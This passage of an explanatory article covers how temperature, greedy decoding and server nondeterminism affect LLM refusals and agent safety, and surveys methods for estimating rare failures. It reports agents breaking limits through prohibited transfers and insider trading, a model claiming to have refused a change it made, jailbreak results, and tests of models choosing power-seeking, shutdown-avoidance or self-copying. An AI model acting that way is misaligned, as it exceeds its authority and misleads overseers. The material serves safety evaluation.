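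The odds rule offers another possible explanation. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category, and models complied with 46% of them. Requests about self-harm got the same label almost every time. If compliance was the most likely response to some of the copyright requests, a higher temperature would reduce it, just as it slightly reduced Mistral's insider trading. That reduction could outweigh a small increase in compliance with requests that the models normally refuse. Larsen's results don't settle which explanation is right, and both may be.

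Some of the flips come from the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and sometimes gave different labels to the same text. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five identical responses at temperature zero for 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels on nine of those requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened on only one request out of 643. Judge noise is therefore a poor explanation for the rise in Llama's flips from 5.1% to 23.6%, though it inflates Qwen's figures. Many flips are also minor changes between a refusal and a partial answer. Pooled across all 20 configurations, the label changed on 24.9% of requests, but on only 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals.

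As with the trading agents, the effect of temperature depends on the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared fine-tuned models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Llama-based models always gave more harmful answers on average at 0.7, while Mistral-based models showed no discernible difference.

### Keeping refusals at high temperatures

Some developers want high temperatures for variety, for example in fiction. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured how this affects refusals and proposed a remedy. They gave seven open models 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model ought to refuse. They first recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then drew ten responses to every prompt at T = 2.0, using cut-offs to keep the text readable. On average, 91.9% of responses to prompts that a model had refused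 under greedy decoding were still refusals. The lowest figure was 84%, for Qwen3.8-27B on one of the three sets of prompts.

Repeated draws raise the risk, but by less than they would if every draw on every prompt had the same independent chance of losing the refusal. At 8.1% per draw, 57% of prompts would then lose their refusal at least once in ten draws. The measured share was 14.5% to 38.2%, depending on the model. Part of the gap arises because the measured share counts only coherent answers, while the 8.1% includes some garbled ones. The rest probably arises because lost refusals are concentrated on certain prompts, while many others are safe even at this temperature.

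Refusal-gated decoding takes the decision whether to refuse at temperature zero and leaves everything else to the high temperature. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt once, and the software stores the intermediate results so that it can reuse them.
2. The model begins a greedy answer. After each token, the software compares the text with a list of known refusal openings, such as "I'm sorry".
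3. As soon as the text no longer matches any opening, the software throws the greedy tokens away and draws a fresh answer from the original prompt at the high temperature.
4. If the text still matches when the greedy answer is complete, the software returns that answer, which is the refusal.

The check adds little time because refusals tend to begin the same way. On one set of harmful prompts, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals began with the same four words, so a few tokens are usually enough to rule out a refusal. The method added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical time for prompts that the model did not refuse, whereas writing a full greedy answer first would have nearly doubled it. A variant that uses the model's internal activations to skip the check in clear cases added at most 0.5%.

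At T = 2.0 the method raised the share of refusals kept from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of prompts that lost their refusal at least once in ten draws fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. At least 98.1% of the prompts that a model would answer still went through ordinary sampling, so their answers stayed as varied as before. Most of the remaining losses occurred because the list missed a refusal. Qwen2.5-7B worded a fifth of its refusals in ways that the list missed, and about a fifth of the responses it then drew for those prompts were not refusals.

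The method cannot help when the greedy answer is harmful, because the text then matches no refusal opening and the software passes the prompt on to ordinary sampling. The user is as likely to get a harmful answer as without the method. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the method preserves whatever the developers trained the model to refuse, including harmless requests it refuses by mistake. In terms of the odds rule, the method makes refusal nearly certain where the model was already more likely than not to refuse.

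It would also miss much of what goes wrong in agents. The experiments used single replies of at most 128 tokens, and the check looks for an apology at the start. An agent that changes a database without approval is usually doing a legitimate task, where there is no refusal to preserve. Khurdi found models that made a forbidden change while stating that they had refused to, and a check of the opening words would have passed those runs as safe.

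Howard and colleagues took prompts that a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding and measured how often a draw at T = 2.0 was harmful. The share ranged from 0.7% to 1.4%. They call this a low risk, and it is for one user, especially since some of the harmful labels may be mistakes by the AI judges. But if a fleet of agents made a million such draws, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 harmful answers.

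### Who can still set the temperature

Developers who use the strongest commercial models mostly cannot adjust the temperature, as the earlier examples from Anthropic, Google and AWS suggest. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the setting for those newer models too. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, fixes the temperature of kimi-k2.6 in its own service.

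OpenAI is a partial exception, because it restricts temperature only when reasoning is on. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra cannot run without reasoning, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can. A developer who wants to run one of these last three at a lower temperature has to turn off its reasoning, which may well reduce safety more than the lower temperature improves it.

The people who can still set the temperature freely are therefore mainly those who run open models on their own hardware or through a host that allows it. Researchers have mostly tested these open models, many of which are small. The results may not carry over to frontier models that reason at length before they act, since those models sample many more tokens before reaching a decision. Refusal-gated decoding was tested at temperatures from 1.0 to 2.0, and its main results come from T = 2.0, twice the value that providers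 such as Anthropic fix for their models. The trading results cover temperatures from 0 to 1, which are closer to normal use.

None of these studies measured how temperature affects a severe action that is also very rare. DeepSeek's and Mistral's violations were common enough to count in 300 samples. For a harmful token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at T = 1, the odds rule gives about 1 in 520,000 at T = 0.7. A tester would need around 1.5 million runs to see even three failures at that rate, and would have to repeat the test for each temperature and prompt version.

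## Why temperature zero does not remove the risk

An operator can prevent failures that depend on a single improbable token by turning off random sampling and using greedy decoding. But greedy output often still varies from run to run, and a model can still take a harmful action if that action is its most likely one. Greedy decoding also makes the copies in a fleet behave more alike, so they may all fail at once.

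### Why greedy output varies

A model's scores come out of many long sums. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Say a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 three times and ends with 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets 1,000 and 8, and rounds their sum to 1,010. (The exact answer is 1,012.)

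The order in which a model's numbers are added depends on how busy the server is. Most models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which contain many processing units that work in parallel. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives an example with two units. When a single request arrives, the software splits its sum between the units to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests arrive together, there are enough sums to keep both units busy without splitting any, so the software adds the same request's numbers in sequence, as a + b + c + d.

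Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that greedy output varies mainly because the number of requests a server processes together changes. Multiplying a row of numbers alone can give a different result from multiplying it in a batch of 2,048 rows. Users cannot see how many other requests the server is handling, so the variation looks random to them. It is often attributed to parallel units finishing in an unpredictable order, but repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

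The AI lab then asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab repeated the test with *batch-invariant* routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

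Rounding differences are tiny, so they change a greedy choice only when the top two tokens are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how far token probabilities shifted in four open models when other requests shared the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted significantly, while those close to 0 or 1 shifted much less. Rounding is therefore very unlikely to make greedy decoding choose a harmful token with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

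The variation that remains at temperature zero can still lead to harm indirectly. A long run contains many near-ties between tokens, most of them as trivial as how to word Feynman's birthplace, and any of them can send the agent into a different context, where the harmful action may be the most likely one. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared the answers Llama 3.1 8B gave when it handled requests one at a time with its answers to the same requests in changing batches. The answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but diverged quickly after the first difference.

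Refusals can also vary at temperature zero. In Larsen's tests, the labels still changed on 5% to 12% of harmful requests. Some of these changes were judge noise, but the answers themselves often varied too. Even so, a single test of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of five tests 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

In the insider-trading tests by Libert and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5.3% of samples at temperature zero. With one fixed scenario and a fully repeatable model, the rate would have been either 0% or 100%. Rounding probably explains this variation too, and it would also explain why their repeated batches differed as much at low temperatures as at high ones.

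### The cost of repeatable output

Batch-invariant routines are slower because they cannot adapt to the amount of work. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server that normally produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds took 55 seconds with these routines, or 42 after some improvements. Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes that use the same approach. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large jobs. The mode also slows every request in the batch. When one request out of eleven needed repeatable output, the server's total speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

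Their own method, LLM-42, lets the server work at full speed and then checks the result:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batch happens to be running.
2. The same model processes those tokens again in a single pass of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order.
3. If the two versions agree, the server releases the tokens to the user.
4. If they differ, the server keeps the checked version of the first differing token, discards everything after it and continues from there.

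The check is fast because a model can process many existing tokens in parallel but must generate new ones in sequence. Only requests that need repeatable output go through it. In the eleven-request example, the server ran at 911 tokens per second. When every request needed checking, the server regenerated at most 11% of tokens. Zhao and colleagues instead fill each batch with dummy entries so that its size stays constant during generation. This was 15% to 324% faster than batch-invariant routines.

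A deterministic mode does not always produce identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested two configurations each of vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations gave identical scores throughout. With Gemma 3 4B, all four gave some different scores in every type of test, for example when the batch changed or when the server reused stored results from an earlier request. Different scores often still lead to the same token, but an operator who needs exact repeatability should test the mode with the model they plan to use. Qin and colleagues also built a server with a machine-checked proof of determinism, and its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

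### When the most likely action is harmful

Even perfect repeatability would not make an agent safe. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two open models at temperature zero in a simulated bank. The rules allowed no transfer above $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment into several transfers. The requests were ordinary business tasks with no attempt to trick the model, although some included pressure to break the rules. In a third of the 1,500 scenarios, the model had no tools and could only reply in text.

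The table shows how often the models made or attempted a prohibited transfer when they had tools.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Claimed administrator's permission | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama's replies never broke the rules, and at most 18% of Mistral's did for any type of request. Testing only the models' written replies would therefore have missed most of the problem.

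A fully repeatable greedy agent either always fails in a given situation or never does, so its failure rate is the share of situations in which it fails. Rerunning the same situation cannot change the result, but altering the situation might. Describing the transfer as an internal adjustment instead of an emergency raised Llama's rate from 12% to 85%.

Yu and colleagues did not repeat identical runs, so they did not show that each failure would recur. One of their examples suggests that some might not. The agent was asked to move $2,000 as an internal correction. It made two transfers of $1,000 in a version of the bank that let violations through, but tried to send the full $2,000 in a version that blocked them. The agent supposedly received the same information in both versions, so a repeatable agent should have started the same way. Either the greedy output varied or the set-ups differed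 in a way the paper does not mention.

Both models are also old and fairly weak, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. But they show that harmful actions can be common without random sampling. Mistral Small also engaged in insider trading frequently at every temperature, including zero.

### Ten thousand copies, one input

Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent receive the same security notice and have otherwise identical contexts. If each copy draws independently and has a 0.1% chance of deleting the wrong files, about ten will do so. The number will be between 4 and 17 about 97% of the time.

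With repeatable greedy decoding, either none of the copies delete the files or all 10,000 do. If the deletion depends on a single token with a probability of 0.1%, none of them will, and greedy decoding has solved the problem. But some other notice might make deletion the most likely action. Suppose that this is true of one notice in 1,000. Both methods then produce ten failures per notice on average, but with very different distributions:

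| | Independent draws, 0.1% risk on every notice | Greedy decoding, fails on 1 notice in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per notice | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 99.995% | 0.1% |
| Chance of more than 50 failures | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| Chance that a single trial copy fails on a notice that will cause failures | About 0.1% | 100% |

Real fleets fall somewhere in between. If N copies each have failure probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two copies' results, the number of failures has

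variance = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ].

For 10,000 copies that each fail with probability p = 0.001, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 3 if the copies are independent and 316 if they always act alike. A correlation of only 0.01 between copies raises it from 3 to 32, so even a slight tendency to fail together matters in a large fleet.

Scattered failures are better when each one does limited damage that people can repair. A support team can restore ten customers' files in a day, but perhaps not 10,000. Scattered failures can also give a warning if the copies read the notice one after another. The first failure then comes after about 1,000 runs on average, and an operator who notices it can stop the remaining copies.

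Scattering does not help if a single failure would be catastrophic, such as an agent publishing a hospital's patient records. In the table, independent draws make at least one failure almost certain for each notice, while greedy decoding keeps the chance at 0.1%. Over 1,000 notices, however, the chance of at least one failure under greedy decoding rises to 63%.

Greedy decoding also makes trial runs much more informative. An operator can have one copy handle the notice in an isolated test environment before the others see it. If the output is exactly repeatable and the contexts are identical, that trial shows what every copy will do. With independent draws, the trial copy would almost certainly pass, and the operator would learn very little. In practice, agents working for different customers have different contexts, so one successful trial is weaker evidence than this example implies.

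Sampling limits failures to scattered copies of an agent only if each copy is unlikely to fail. If a notice is so misleading that each copy has a 90% chance of deleting the files, about 9,000 out of 10,000 copies will delete them.

### Does deterministic testing hide risk?

A greedy test shows whether the most likely response to a prompt is harmful, but not how likely the harmful alternatives are. This limitation is central to the safety argument in *Stochastic CHAOS*, a polemic against deterministic inference. Suppose a prompt has a safe greedy answer and a 1% chance of a harmful one when the model samples. The greedy test detects no risk, yet someone who samples 16 answers has about a 15% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

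The paper reports results for seven open models on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For Llama 3.1 8B, greedy decoding gave a harmful answer to 6% of prompts, but sampling eight answers per prompt gave at least one harmful answer for 32% of them. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 3% and 28%. Phi-2, which was much less safe under greedy decoding, went from 60% to 75%. The paper concludes that greedy tests miss the largest share of risk in the models that look safest on them.

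These figures only weakly support that conclusion. The paper describes them as coming from "our simulations", and it compares the chance of harm in at least one of eight random draws with the chance of harm in a single greedy answer. A 32% chance of at least one harmful draw in eight is compatible with an average risk per draw of anything from about 5% to 32%. So for Llama, a single random draw might be no more dangerous than the greedy answer.

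The basic argument still holds for any agent that samples in deployment, because a greedy test measures a different system from the one people will use. If the deployed agent also uses greedy decoding, on a server with repeatable output, those harmful draws never happen. Sampling is still useful in testing, because a greedy test gives the same clean result whether the harmful action has a probability of 0.01% or 49%. At 49%, a slight change in wording could make the harmful action the most likely one, and repeated sampling would show how close it was.

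*Stochastic CHAOS* proposes that developers aim for a stable distribution of outputs and stable meaning instead of identical text. For safety, this would mean an agent's failure probability stays the same across servers and software updates, even though individual runs differ. But it also accepts that exact repeatability is very useful for debugging, regression tests (which check that an update has not broken anything) and some audits. vLLM recommends its batch-invariant mode for similar purposes, and Gond and colleagues add safety audits to the list of uses for repeatability.

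Reproducing an agent's random draws is most useful for rare failures. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's folder because of a draw with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Engineers can see the deletion again in one attempt if they reproduce the original draws, but they will need about 10,000 attempts on average if they re-run the task with fresh draws.

### Repeatable sampling

Engineers can get this benefit without greedy decoding if they record the seed. One way to make sampling repeatable is to add random noise to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total:

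chosen token = the i with the largest z_i / T + g_i, where g_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

Here z_i is the token's score, T is the temperature and u_i is a random number between 0 and 1. This method selects each token with exactly the probability that the softmax formula gives it. Gond and colleagues describe how SGLang computes the noise from the seed with a fixed formula, so the same input and seed always give the same token. Zhao and colleagues give each request its own sequence of random numbers, which could otherwise change when the request moves to another place in the batch.

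The choice of seeds matters for a fleet because copies that share a seed make the same draws when they receive the same input. Many developers set the seed to 42. The table uses the security notice example again, assuming that the server's output is fully repeatable and that the deletion depends on one token with a probability of 0.1%.

| Method | Can engineers replay a run exactly? | Failures among 10,000 copies |
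|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Yes | None |
| Sampling, same seed for every copy | Yes | 99.9% chance of none, 0.1% chance of 10,000 |
| Sampling, different recorded seed for each copy | Yes | About 10 |

A shared seed allows a rare draw to affect the whole fleet at once. A shared seed also makes retries useless, because an agent that restarts with the same seed and context will make the same mistake. Giving each run its own seed and recording that seed avoids both problems and still allows an exact replay.

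To reproduce a run exactly, engineers need the seed, the full context, the tool results and the same version of the model. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only on the same hardware and software, and Cohere, which offers a seed setting for its commercial models, warns that model updates may invalidate old seeds. If a provider offers no seed setting, a company may be unable to reproduce a harmful run exactly, even with a complete record of it.

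## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Suppose a developer runs an agent n times, in situations drawn at random from those it will meet in use, and sees no failures. If the average failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, since ln 0.05 is about −3. The developer can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. To claim a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, they need about three million runs without a failure.

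| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a billion runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The bound applies only to the mix of situations the developer tested. Three million clean runs of a single request would show that the agent handles that request safely, but the agent might still fail every time in some rare situation.

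Measuring a rate takes far more runs than bounding it. If each run fails with probability p, a tester needs to see about 100 failures, and so do about 100/p runs, to get an estimate with a standard error of 10% of the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an event with a probability of one in a billion would require about 100 billion runs. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each run than whether it failed.

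### Forecasting from near misses

A test with no failures doesn't show how close the model came to failing. A model may refuse two harmful requests even though it had a 1% chance of complying with the first and a one-in-a-trillion chance with the second. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this difference to forecast failures that have not yet happened.

The researchers start from the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one fixed query, answered once, produces a given behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, a tester can calculate this chance without sampling any answers, by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. The researchers could therefore measure probabilities far too small to estimate by counting sampled answers.

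If n queries have elicitation probabilities p_1 to p_n, three quantities describe the risk:

- *worst-query risk* is the largest of the p_i;
- *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose p_i exceeds a threshold, such as 50%;
- *aggregate risk* is 1 − Π(1 − p_i), the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once.

With a high threshold, behaviour frequency measures how often the model is in situations where it routinely fails. Aggregate risk also includes failures that come from rare draws. In some of the tests by Jones and colleagues, aggregate risk was high even though no single query had a high elicitation probability.

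The forecast works as follows:

1. The tester collects m queries from the same source as the queries expected in deployment, and finds the elicitation probability p of each.
2. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores. For each one, they calculate the share of the m queries that score at least as high.
4. They fit a straight line to these ten points, ln(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
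5. For a deployment with n queries, they find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n. This is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. They then convert it back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^−12 and the highest is 10^−6. The exponent halves as the share of queries falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. On a straight line through these two points, it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the worst query is therefore 10^−3 among 10,000 queries and 10^−1.5, or about 3%, among 100,000. So the forecast for deployment can include a fairly effective query even when no query in the test had more than a one-in-a-million chance of success.

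The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. For a broad class of distributions, the largest of many random values follows one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that looks straight on this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel pattern. They support this assumption with tests and with an analogy to how models improve during training, but they do not prove it.

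The researchers' main tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries about each. They then used small sets of queries to forecast the results of large ones, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each test set. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

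| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten, which implies that a minority were wrong by several orders of magnitude. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time and the bell curve 72% of the time. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

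These tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, but a real harmful answer can take many forms. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error for worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

They also tested misaligned actions, using 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). Each prompt set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant for some field, such as sales or medicine. The model then answered questions with two options, one of which involved gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that any prompt would give the misaligned option were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts using the bell curve. Forecasts are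 most useful when no system prompt in the test has made the model more likely to choose the misaligned option than the other one. In those cases, the errors were 14 points for the method and 18 for the bell curve, so the method's relative advantage was much smaller.

Testing how a model chooses between two written options is a weak substitute for observing what an agent does over a long run. An agent can reach the same harm by many routes, so a tester would need many runs to estimate each elicitation probability. The study also used old models, and its largest deployments were only 1,000 times the size of the test.

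More fundamentally, the forecast assumes that the worst queries in deployment follow the same trend as the worst queries in the test. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains an odd phrase that makes the model fail every time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the phrase. The ten highest scores would come from ordinary queries, and a line through them would contain no information about the phrase. A developer can reduce this problem by updating the forecast with real queries after release, as Jones and colleagues suggest.

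### Making failures common and correcting for it

Another approach is to take a single situation and measure a failure probability that is too small to count. *Importance sampling* does this with an altered model that fails much more often. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model produces output y, and q(y) the probability that the altered model does. Let Φ(y) be 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is not. Then

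failure probability = average of Φ(y) over draws from p = average of Φ(y) × p(y)/q(y) over draws from q.

The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the *weight* of an output, and it corrects for how much more often the altered model produces that output than the original does. Suppose a harmful output has a probability of one in a million in the original model and 10% in the altered one. In 1,000 draws from the altered model, a tester sees it about 100 times. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million. An equally precise estimate from counting failures in the original model would take about 100 million draws.

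The method can give very inaccurate estimates if the altered model makes only some kinds of harmful output more common. Suppose the original model can also fail in a second way, with a probability of nine in a million, so that the true total is ten in a million. If the altered model has only a one-in-100-million chance of failing in the second way, 1,000 draws will almost certainly include none of these failures. The tester sees about 100 failures with identical weights and gets an estimate of one in a million, which looks precise but is ten times too low. About one in 100,000 such tests would include a failure of the second kind, whose weight of 900 would push the estimate up to about 90%. These rare overestimates make the method correct on average, but a single test will almost always give an estimate that is far too low.

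Long outputs make this harder. The weight of an output is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences between the models multiply. If the original model gives each token 1.01 times the probability that the altered model does, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000.

Yang and colleagues build the altered model by training the original one to misbehave, which they call *iterative unalignment*. They first choose a hint, a quantity that tends to rise as the model gets closer to the failure. If the event is that a certain token appears, the hint is the average log probability of that token at each step. Training then repeats three steps:

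1. Draw a batch of outputs from the altered model, which starts out identical to the original.
2. Adjust the model to raise the hint, with a penalty for moving its token probabilities away from the original's.
3. Check how much the weights vary. If they vary too much, strengthen the penalty; if they vary little, relax it.

After 300 rounds, the method draws fresh outputs from the altered model and applies the formula. It requires no example of a real failure in advance, which matters when finding one might take a billion runs.

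Most of their tests used deliberately simple events, such as a given token appearing within 50 tokens of text. They could accurately calculate the true probabilities of these events from the original model's token probabilities, even at one in a billion. The table shows the savings over ordinary sampling on GPT-2 when 95% of estimates must be within a factor of ten of the true probability.

| Event | Probability | Saving in draws | Saving in computing, with training |
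|---|---|---|---|
| One token appears within 50 tokens | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | about 84,000 times | about 950 times |
| Three tokens appear in order within 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10^−6 | 2,090 times | 35 times |
| Three tokens appear in any order within 10 tokens | 3.7 × 10^−6 | 196 times | 11 times |
| Three common tokens appear in order within 10 tokens | 2.6 × 10^−3 | 12 times | None: about 60 times more expensive |

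The method is most useful for very rare events, where training takes little compute compared with ordinary sampling. It saves less compute when the event can happen in several ways, as with tokens that can appear in any order. It may therefore help less with agents, whose failures can usually happen in many ways. The method was tested only on GPT-2 and the larger Gemma-2, which has just 2.6 billion parameters.

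For a realistic failure, someone also has to think of a good hint. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data. That failure requires a delete command, so the command's probability could serve as the hint. However, a hint based on one command would miss every other way of deleting data, much as the altered model missed the second kind of failure.

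The reduction in draws has been smaller for actual harmful outputs. According to Yang and colleagues, a method by Rico Angell and colleagues that alters the model's internal activations needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws to estimate the probability of harmful outputs that occur around 1 in 10,000 times. The method needs existing examples of the harmful behaviour.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from physics that does not require altering the model. The researchers cut a finished text at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the change by a rule that favours unusual texts. They repeat this while varying how strongly the rule favours such texts, then combine the results to recover the original probabilities. They tested the technique on a model that writes children's stories, and the rare event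 was a story that is very hard to read. Using about 400 million tokens, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could with the same number of tokens.

They also found that many of the rare stories repeated a syllable dozens of times, and that the model gave this nonsense a surprisingly high probability. But the technique relies on a score that rises gradually towards the rare event. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their token events, it found none with a probability below about 1 in 100,000.

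### Splitting and weighted ensembles

*Splitting* breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose a score measures how close the model is to failure, which happens at level 6. If each level has a 10% chance of leading to the next, the failure probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million. A tester can estimate each of the six steps separately, with perhaps a thousand samples at each. At each step, they discard the samples that fall short of the next level, copy the rest, vary the copies and continue from there.

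Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to rare situations instead of rare draws. They estimated how often a random input makes a model output a particular token under greedy decoding, for probabilities between 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 100,000. Importance sampling over input texts often found no such input and so gave an estimate of zero, which is the most dangerous kind of error in a safety test. Their method avoids many of these failures by searching the model's internal activations instead of texts, but it relies on an approximate description of which activations normally occur.

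The models had only one, two or four layers. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, splitting beat the strongest rival method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, a rival that tended to overestimate could do better. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer that rival.

A *weighted ensemble* applies a similar idea to a model's text while the model writes it. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers to the same prompt and pause them all every few tokens. They sort the unfinished answers into groups, then copy answers in small groups and drop some from large ones so that every group has the same number. Each answer carries a weight, and copying or dropping answers leaves each group's total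 weight unchanged.

For example, suppose that 100 unfinished stories each have a weight of 1%, and that 98 are cheerful and two are hostile. After sorting, there are 50 cheerful stories with a weight of 1.96% each and 50 hostile ones with a weight of 0.04% each. Half of the remaining work goes into the hostile stories, which are the most likely to turn toxic, but they still count for only 2% in total. If five of the hostile stories and none of the cheerful ones end up toxic, the estimated chance of a toxic story is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%. Every token still comes from the original model, so the method doesn't require training an altered one.

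The estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes it vary widely from run to run. For toxic stories with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best grouping needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. It used the model's internal activations early in the story and a toxicity score later on. With the toxicity score alone, the method needed over twice as many samples as ordinary sampling, and with random groups over five times as many. Liu and colleagues report that their best estimates were within a few per cent of the true probability, but they took that probability from about a million ordinary samples, of which only about 13 can have been toxic. Chance alone would make such a count uncertain by about 28%, so the close match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

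They also estimated how often Llama 3.1 8B complies with harmful requests. In three categories of harm, their estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for two methods based on altered models. The probability of compliance was between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough that a tester could have measured it by counting.

The researchers' method had a clearer advantage when they broadened the definition of a toxic story, which made such stories about seven times as common. Its estimates from the existing samples were off by 1% to 14%. The methods based on altered models gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. Developers often revise what they count as harmful, so reusing samples could spare them from starting again.

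### Drawing realistic examples of rare failures

To fix a rare failure, a developer needs examples of it as well as an estimate of how often it occurs. *Posterior sampling* produces these examples by drawing only outputs that show the failure, in the same relative proportions as the original model would produce them. The simplest method is to sample from the model repeatedly and discard outputs that don't show the failure, but a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 then takes an average of 100,000 draws per example.

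Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested in *PosteriorBench* whether methods that need less compute produce realistic examples. They collected a billion short responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and searched them for seven behaviours, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. This gave them genuine examples for 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They compared these examples with the outputs of altered models, measuring how much of the range of genuine examples each model covered and how plausible its outputs were.

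No method was both efficient and realistic. Asking the model to show the behaviour, or altering its activations, needed few model runs but stopped improving after about 100,000. Training the model on genuine examples caught up with these methods after about a million runs, most of which were used to find the examples. None of the more elaborate training methods that Xun and colleagues took from earlier work was more efficient.

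One prompt asked what "get sandbagged" means. In the rare cases where the unaltered model swore, it gave a normal definition that happened to include a swear word. The model with altered activations produced strings of broken, obscene words, so studying its outputs would not show a developer how the real failure occurs.

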